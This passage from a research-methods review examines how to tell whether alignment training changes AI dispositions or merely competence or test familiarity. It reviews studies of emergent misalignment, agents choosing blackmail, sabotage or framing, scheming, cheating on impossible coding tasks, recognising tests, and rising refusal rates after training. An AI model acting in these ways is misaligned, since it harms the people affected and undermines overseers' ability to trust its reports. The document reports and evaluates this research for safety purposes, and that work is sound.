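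Capability-only runs avoid this error. In the same invented world, they would raise reasoning without raising honesty, so $k$ would be 0 and all 4 points would remain. But the competence they add has to be the kind that the honesty training added. A run that teaches mathematics, for instance, is weak evidence about the effect of extra facts. The runs must also leave dispositions unchanged, and they may not. When Hunter and colleagues trained models on neutral data designed to elicit no particular trait, they still found small shifts. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, became slightly more willing to comply with harmful requests and showed less concern for the user. Measuring refusal and other dispositions after capability-only training would reveal some of these side effects.

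Where possible, it is safer to score honesty only on questions that the starting model, the honesty-trained copy and the control copy can all answer, which holds competence fixed within the test.

### "No significant change" in capability

Developers often skip the adjustment by reporting that capability didn't change significantly. Suppose reasoning rose by 0.5 points more than under control training, with a standard error of 1. The 95% interval runs from −1.5 to 2.5, so the change isn't significant. But the interval includes a true change of 2 points. If each point of reasoning comes with 1.5 points of honesty, that change would explain 3 points of an honesty gain.

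Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes there was a meaningful change unless the data rule it out. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard version, two one-sided tests. The researcher chooses the smallest change that would matter, $\delta$, then tests whether the data rule out both a change of $+\delta$ or more and a change of $-\delta$ or less. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

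The rate $k$ can be used to choose $\delta$. If the developer wants competence to explain at most 1.5 points of the honesty gain, $\delta$ is $1.5/k = 1.5/1.5 = 1$ point of reasoning. The 90% interval in the example, −1.1 to 2.1, extends beyond ±1 point, so it does not support the claim of no change. For an 80% chance of passing when the true change is zero, the standard error must be about $\delta/2.93 = 0.34$. If the difference between a matched pair of runs typically varies by 1.5 points, that requires about 20 pairs.

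Domingues and colleagues used a looser rule, flagging any model that lost more than 5 points of capability while becoming more misaligned. This rule catches serious damage but would miss a loss of 4.9 points, which could move an honesty score by 7 points at the rate in the worked example. Their other checks are more reassuring. Across runs, changes in capability correlated only weakly (at most 0.27 in absolute value) with changes in hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, and the matched controls hardly changed.

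Some studies do report a bound. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that its training preserved capability "within the resolution of this evaluation". The evaluation ruled out excess changes of more than about 2 to 3 percentage points in which questions a model could solve. A bound applies only to the setting that produced it. Kaplan could bound the drift in Qwen's self-interest at ±3 points after training on data that was three-quarters harmful, but only with reasoning on. The same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning off.

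### Ceilings and items that change meaning

A model that already scores near the top of a test has little room to improve. In Kaplan's study, a judge gave 97% of the control run's self-interest replies the top mark of 7 when reasoning was on, so a real improvement would barely have raised the score. The best remedy is to write items on which the starting model scores near the middle of the range.

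Rescaling can help to compare models with different starting points, but the choice of scale affects the result. If a model misbehaves at a rate of $r$ before training and $r'$ afterwards, Domingues and colleagues report the rise as a share of the room available:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

Their deception items come from MASK, and models lie on many of them even before any bad training. Llama 3.3 70B started at 0.46 and rose by 0.237 on average, while Gemma 4 31B started at 0.70 and rose by 0.123. Llama's raw rise was almost twice as large, but the rescaled shifts were nearly the same, at 0.446 and 0.425. Honesty training can likewise be measured in points gained or in the share of lies removed. Raising an honesty score from 60 to 70 removes a quarter of the remaining lies, while raising it from 90 to 95 removes half, so a developer who chooses the scale after seeing the results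 can decide which gain looks larger.

A change score also assumes that the test measures the same thing before and after, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. *Does improvement in self-management skills predict improvement in quality of life*, a study of heart patients, checks for this before analysing any change. It tests whether each question relates to the underlying trait in the same way on every occasion. Honesty training can break measurement invariance if some test questions resemble the training examples, because the model may then respond to the familiar pattern with the reply it was trained to give.

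A developer can use item response theory to check a gain in honesty question by question. If a model's honesty $\theta$ rises from 0 to 0.5, its chance of an honest answer, $\sigma(\theta - b)$, should rise from 27% to 38% on a hard question ($b = 1$), from 50% to 62% on a middling one ($b = 0$) and from 73% to 82% on an easy one ($b = -1$). If the rate of honest answers to one question jumps from 50% to 90% while the others follow this pattern, that question has probably become easier for some other reason. The developer can then recalculate the gain without such questions, provided they fixed the rule for dropping them in advance. Domingues and colleagues took the blunter precaution of excluding every test item on the same subject as the training data.

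Another approach is to make the models equally familiar with the task before testing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes "train-before-test", which trains every model on the test's kind of task before comparing them. For honesty, the developer could give every copy practice in the answer format on unrelated content. This can fail, because on reasoning tasks the results depended heavily on which practice data was used.

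### The matrix of change scores

With enough training runs, a developer can build a multitrait-multimethod matrix from changes in scores instead of the scores themselves. Each run is treated as one subject, and each entry is the correlation between two changes, such as the change in judged honesty and the change in end-state honesty. *A longitudinal multilevel CFA-MTMM model for interchangeable and structurally different methods* (Koch, Schultze and colleagues, 2014) presents a formal version of this approach for people measured repeatedly.

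The amount of training has to vary between runs, for example by changing the share of honesty examples as Kaplan did with harmful advice. Otherwise the true changes may hardly vary, and the correlations will mostly reflect noise. If only one thing changes, by different amounts in different runs, the matrix should look like this:

| Pair of changes | Only honesty changes | Only competence changes | Only the response to the judged-text format changes |
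|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty in judged text, honesty by end state | High | High | Near zero |
| Honesty in judged text, reasoning in judged text | Near zero | High | High |
| Honesty in judged text, reasoning by end state | Near zero | High | Near zero |
| Reasoning in judged text, reasoning by end state | Near zero | High | Near zero |

The competence column assumes that both honesty tests require the competence in question. In that case, matching changes in the two honesty scores can't distinguish a change in honesty from a change in competence, so the reasoning rows are necessary. A real run will usually show a mix of all three patterns.

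Li and Ni found that the errors in two scores from the same training run correlated at 0.28, which inflates the correlation between the scores. They recommend correlating one score from one seed with the other score from a different seed. This also works for change scores, as long as both runs had the same base model and the same training. Correcting for measurement error afterwards is risky because the correction fails when reliability is low, as it often is for change scores.

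Domingues and colleagues computed a matrix of this kind from 104 training runs and eight kinds of misbehaviour, after subtracting each dataset's average. The first principal component captured 77.5% of the variance, so the behaviours mostly rose together. Deception was the main exception and dominated the second component. A general tendency to misbehave would produce this pattern, but so might a shared method, because the same two judges graded free text for all eight behaviours. The matrix can't separate these explanations because it includes no second format. The 104 runs also come from only eight models, which ranked similarly from one dataset to the next (an average rank correlation of 0.80). Much of the first component may therefore reflect some models changing more than others, whatever the behaviour.

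Hunter and colleagues found more structure when they pushed models towards many different traits. Their factor analysis of 19 traits produced three factors, which accounted for about half of the variance and appeared in all three of their models. One grouped power-seeking with narcissism and sycophancy, another grouped agreeableness with care for the user, and the third grouped honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. The emergent misalignment runs had a single dominant direction, so the structure of a change matrix seems to depend on what the runs train, and a developer shouldn't reuse a matrix from a different kind of training.

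A change matrix needs many runs because change scores are noisy. Suppose the true correlation is 0.8 between the two honesty changes and 0.2 between the honesty and reasoning changes. By Fisher's approximation, an 80% chance of success takes roughly this many independent runs:

| Reliability of the change scores | Correlations the developer will see | Runs to show that the larger one isn't zero | Runs to tell the two apart |
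|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 and 0.10 | 47 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 and 0.16 | 17 | 50 |

Average changes take far fewer runs to estimate. If the difference between matched honesty and control runs varies by 3 points from pair to pair, about seven pairs are enough to detect a net gain of 4 points. A developer with a few dozen runs or fewer should therefore compare average changes across traits and formats, using the same logic as the matrix. A pure gain in honesty raises both honesty scores and doesn't change the reasoning scores, a pure gain in competence raises all four scores, and a pure method effect raises only the two judged-text scores.

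### What to report

A report on a training method should include:

1. The disposition the training was meant to change, and the changes predicted for every trait before training began.
2. The base models, the number of seeds for each, and exactly what the control training matched.
3. The average change on every trait and in every format, for every kind of run, including scores that didn't move.
4. The gain that remains after subtracting control training and competence, with an interval from resampling whole runs.
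5. The result of the positive control and the smallest change the tests could detect.
6. An equivalence bound for every claim of "no change".
7. The reasoning setting, system prompt and judge, which should be the same before and after.
8. The share of scores at the top or bottom of the scale, and any items that moved out of line with the rest.

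## What published training studies establish

The best published training studies report only some of the items on that list. Most include a comparison run, and a few of those runs very closely match the training being tested. Studies that report capability scores usually use them only to show that the training didn't reduce capabilities.

### What the alignment tax leaves out

The habit dates from the first assistants that developers tuned on human preferences, around 2022. Researchers found that this tuning could make a model worse at ordinary tasks, and they called the loss an alignment tax or safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists translation, reading comprehension and question answering among the abilities that suffered. Reporting the tax put capability scores beside alignment scores, but it tested only for losses.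 *SAVeR²* (2026) makes this explicit in its definition. If $J_0$ is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and $J_1$ its performance afterwards, the definition amounts to:

$$\text{tax} = \max(0,\; J_0 - J_1)$$

If a model's reasoning score falls from 60 to 52 after alignment training, its alignment tax is 8 points. If the score instead rises to 67, the tax is zero, but the 7-point gain might explain much of a rise in the model's honesty score. A tax of zero is good for the developer's product, but it doesn't rule out improved capability as the source of an alignment gain.

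Safety training can greatly reduce reasoning accuracy. In *Safety Tax* (2025), researchers trained two reasoning models on direct refusals of harmful requests, and their reasoning accuracy fell by 15.2 and 14.6 points. Training on another dataset, SafeChain, reduced accuracy less but also removed less of the harmful behaviour, so there seems to be a trade-off between safety and reasoning.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a different explanation. The reasoning in safety datasets usually comes from another model or a person, so it differs from what the trained model would write. Rewriting the refusal data to suit the trained model led to 30.2% higher average reasoning accuracy than training on the original data, while maintaining safety. Models also lost more reasoning ability the less the data resembled their own output.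 Much of the safety tax may therefore come from training on unfamiliar text. A control run on equally unfamiliar text with no safety content would test this directly.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a case in which models' dispositions seemed to change a lot without much change in capability. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that two comparison datasets did not have this effect. One contained secure code, which rules out coding practice as the cause. The more informative one contained insecure code framed as educational. Models trained on it also learned to write insecure code, but without the wider effect, so learning to write such code can't be the whole cause.

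Betley and colleagues also reported only small drops on some standard capability benchmarks. In *Position*, a critique of misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) object that few such studies check a broader set of capabilities. When they re-scored identical replies with different judges and cutoffs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd material. Of its coherent replies, 5.88% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. A 5% rate after training on bad data may therefore be due more to the data being strange than to it being bad.

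The eight-model study by Domingues and colleagues has stronger evidence on capability. Averaged over the 13 training datasets, some of the changes were:

| Model | Shift towards misalignment (0 to 1) | Change in capability, points | Change in coherent replies, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
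| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |

The two Gemma 3 models shifted by almost the same amount, though one lost nearly 6 points of capability and the other gained a little. The effect therefore doesn't require a loss of capability. Such a loss could still explain part of Ministral's result, since a model that has forgotten a fact looks as if it is hallucinating. The fall in coherence is a separate problem because Domingues and colleagues scored only coherent replies, which may not be typical when training makes many others incoherent.

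A single misalignment rate shows roughly how much a model changed but little about which disposition changed. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions from the original study. Domingues and colleagues found that, averaged across models, training on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. They also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions. In a typical pair, the two models differed by 0.28 on the behaviour that separated them most.

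### Training on documents about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to improve models' alignment by changing the text about AI in their pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's data consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well. Another model's data included a similar quantity of synthetic documents in which the AI systems act badly.

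The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned option and one tempting misaligned option. In one scenario, an AI can make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations from about two thirds of the questions. Before any assistant training, the models chose the misaligned option this often:

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
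|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A change in capability is unlikely to explain the last row. Damage that left a model unable to follow the questions would push its rate of misaligned choices towards 50%. The model also didn't become more capable. After all the models had received the same assistant training, the one with good documents throughout averaged 0.45 on seven capability benchmarks, against 0.49 for the ordinary model. Its score fell from 0.85 to 0.74 on an easy science exam and from 0.66 to 0.55 on a test of physical common sense. Yet under a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose misaligned options only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

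The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI is almost a matched control, because it was trained on as much synthetic text about the same situations. Before assistant training, it was no better than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from what the documents depicted. After assistant training, however, it too chose misaligned options less often than the ordinary model. Some of the lasting benefit may therefore come from training on text about AI misbehaviour, whether or not the AI in the text misbehaves.

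The form of the test is a more serious problem. The questions without matching documents have the same two-option format as the rest, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets. The documents also resemble the questions, since they describe an AI taking one action and explain why it avoided the other. A model could learn which option the AI in such a story picks without becoming any more likely to act that way during a task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for realistic tests with tools. They also trained only one model per condition because each run was expensive.

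Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) compared models' professed values with their choices in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented shipping business in which the model picks one of five ships for a trade route. Before assistant training, they trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control group on the same amount of unrelated text. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship.

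When the charter later conflicted with profit, the charter-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the practice stage with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter. The rate of charter-following fell to 13%. In conversation, the two versions answered questions about the rules similarly well and expressed a preference for rules over profit at similar rates.

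Convergent validity failed in this training experiment, and a developer who relied on conversation would have missed a 77-point change in behaviour. Both versions could describe the charter, so the drop probably reflects a change in disposition rather than knowledge.

In another of their experiments, knowledge is harder to rule out as an explanation. The practice examples demonstrated five of the seven rules, and the test covered the other two. Models that had read the charter followed those two rules more often than control models did (53% against 19% for GLM-4.5-Air, and 37% against 26% for Gemma 3 27B). But the control models had never seen these rules, so they couldn't follow them deliberately. Stating both rules in the prompt for every model would separate knowledge of the rules from the inclination to follow them.

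### Training on reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that the reasons in the training data mattered more than the actions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where an agent can advance its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the model took the harmful action 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

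The assistant refused the misaligned action in both sets of transcripts, so the second set serves as a control for the effect of the reasoning. The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because some of the comparisons gave similar results when repeated with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset.

Both datasets closely resembled the test, though, and Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like scenarios did not improve results on a separate automated audit. This suggests a method effect. They therefore built a dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice lowered the rate as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model trained on it also did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Familiarity with the test format can't easily explain these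 improvements, because the advice data involved no tools and gave the model no goal of its own to protect.

In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. The misalignment rate was 19% without this step and about 1% with it. The questions were the same, so the difference came from the quality of the answers. Quality could include better thinking as well as better values, and the main comparisons don't include capability scores. Refraining from blackmail takes little skill, but a model that examines its situation more carefully may also be quicker to suspect a test. The transfer from giving advice to acting with tools is good evidence of a changed disposition, but it can't rule out that possibility.

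### Rewarding good behaviour

OpenAI's work has the fullest set of comparison runs. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning. For one copy, 5% of the data was conversations in which it was rewarded for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. That copy scored higher on 44 of 53 independently built tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 points higher.

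Another run used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding the traits improved scores on seven. The gains therefore depend on what the training rewarded, not on exposure to ethical dilemmas. A further run used only health conversations and still improved scores on 17 of 19 tests of other subjects, so overlapping topics aren't a good explanation either.

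The trait-trained model also became more capable than the baseline:

| Test | Gain, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 4.7 | 2.2 to 7.1 |
| Competition mathematics | 4.8 | −1.1 to 10.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 7.1 | 4.8 to 9.4 |
| Instruction following | 1.2 | −3.5 to 5.9 |

Jagadeesh and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the training did no damage, and they do show that. But the figures also make it harder to attribute the alignment gains to a change in dispositions, because capability rose by about 4.5 points on average. Competence explains about half of the 9.1-point alignment improvement if each point of capability adds one point on the alignment tests, and nearly all of it if each adds two. The study has no capability-only run from which to estimate the rate. Capability scores for the helpfulness run would be an easy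 substitute. If that model became just as capable without improving on the alignment tests, competence would be an unlikely explanation. However, the published table covers only the trait-trained model and the baseline.

Refusals are another possible explanation. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, against 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, against 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the two models on prompts that neither refused. Scores still rose on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sorting the 20 tests into groups gives a less uniform picture:

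| Tests | Number | Average gain when neither model refused |
|---|---|---|
| New questions on the trained traits | 7 | 0.199 |
| Deception and scheming | 4 | 0.021 |
| Everything else | 9 | 0.079 |

Nearly two thirds of the total gain comes from questions built the same way as the training data. Most of the remaining gain on deception and scheming comes from a single test of deceptive tool use.

Results on the anti-scheming test are hard to interpret. The test comes from a study by Schoen and colleagues (2025) of whether deliberative alignment could reduce scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason through a written safety policy before it answers. In one analysis by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the share of misaligned behaviour on this test fell from 68.0% to 39.4% between two models. Yet their scores were nearly identical, at 0.549 and 0.551, on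 prompts that neither model refused. Leaving out refusals may hide a real improvement, because it excludes cases where a model used to scheme and now declines the task. The improvement could also reflect greater caution in general. Testing both models on harmless tasks in the same settings would help to distinguish these explanations.

Some of the coding tests should be less affected by the competence problem, because they set tasks that can't be solved honestly at any skill level. On these, when neither model refused, the trait-trained model scored 0.364 and the baseline 0.145. But in the paper's analysis of how easily a monitor can catch misbehaviour, the two models cheated on impossible coding tasks at similar rates, 49.7% and 47.3%. Until the difference between the two measurements is explained, the coding result is weak support for a changed disposition.

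Test recognition probably accounts for some of the gain, too. Sixteen of the 53 tests use prompts from real ChatGPT-style traffic, which should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Real traffic may contain fewer situations that elicit misbehaviour, so the gap doesn't prove that the model recognised the artificial tests. Still, 3.6 points is the safer estimate of the improvement users would notice.

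Forty-four improvements also aren't 44 confirmations of one trait. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.107 among 33 alignment tests across 13 OpenAI models, and only 0.063 after subtracting the part that capability predicts. Both figures are higher than chance would produce, so the tests share something besides capability, but not much.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | Trait and form of test | Capability check | Comparison run | Main result | Explanations that remain |
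|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | General misalignment; judged text | Some standard benchmarks | Secure code; insecure code framed as educational | Broad harm from insecure code only | Choice of judge; effects of odd data |
| Domingues and colleagues | Eight behaviours; judged text | Three benchmarks | Same prompts with good answers, for 12 of 13 datasets | Broad shifts in most models, almost none in controls | Shared judges; lost competence in Ministral |
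| Tice and colleagues | Choosing aligned actions; two-option questions | Seven benchmarks, average down 2 to 4 points | Ordinary data; documents about bad AI | Misaligned choices 9%, against 34% | Form of test; chance differences between runs |
| Baines and colleagues | Rules over profit; choices and conversation | Questions about the rules | Same amount of unrelated text | Charter-following falls from 90% to 13%, conversation unchanged | Knowledge, for the two rules not demonstrated |
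| Kutasov and colleagues | Avoiding blackmail and sabotage; agent scenarios and an audit | None beside the main results | Good actions without the reasoning | Misaligned actions 3%, against 15% | Competence; test recognition |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Many traits; 53 tests in varied forms | Four benchmarks, all up | Same compute; same conversations with a helpfulness reward | 44 of 53 tests improve | Competence; refusals; test recognition |

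The firmest evidence that training changed a disposition comes from studies in which models got worse. Bad data made Gemma 3 12B misbehave without making it less capable, and GLM-4.5-Air stopped following a charter it could still describe. Among the attempts at improvement, the advice experiment provides the best evidence that a change carries over to a different form of test, and the pretraining experiment provides the best evidence that competence doesn't explain the change, but neither establishes both. The OpenAI study has the best controls for the content of training, but capability also improved, so the size of any change in disposition is unknown.

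None of these studies used a full multitrait-multimethod design, and a limited search found no training study that did. Contreras computed a matrix across 25 existing models, relating one self-report questionnaire to another. Jagadeesh and colleagues already have much of what they would need for a before-and-after version, including five kinds of run and dozens of tests in different formats. They would still need to group the tests by trait and format, measure capability after every run, add a capability-only run, and repeat each run with several seeds.
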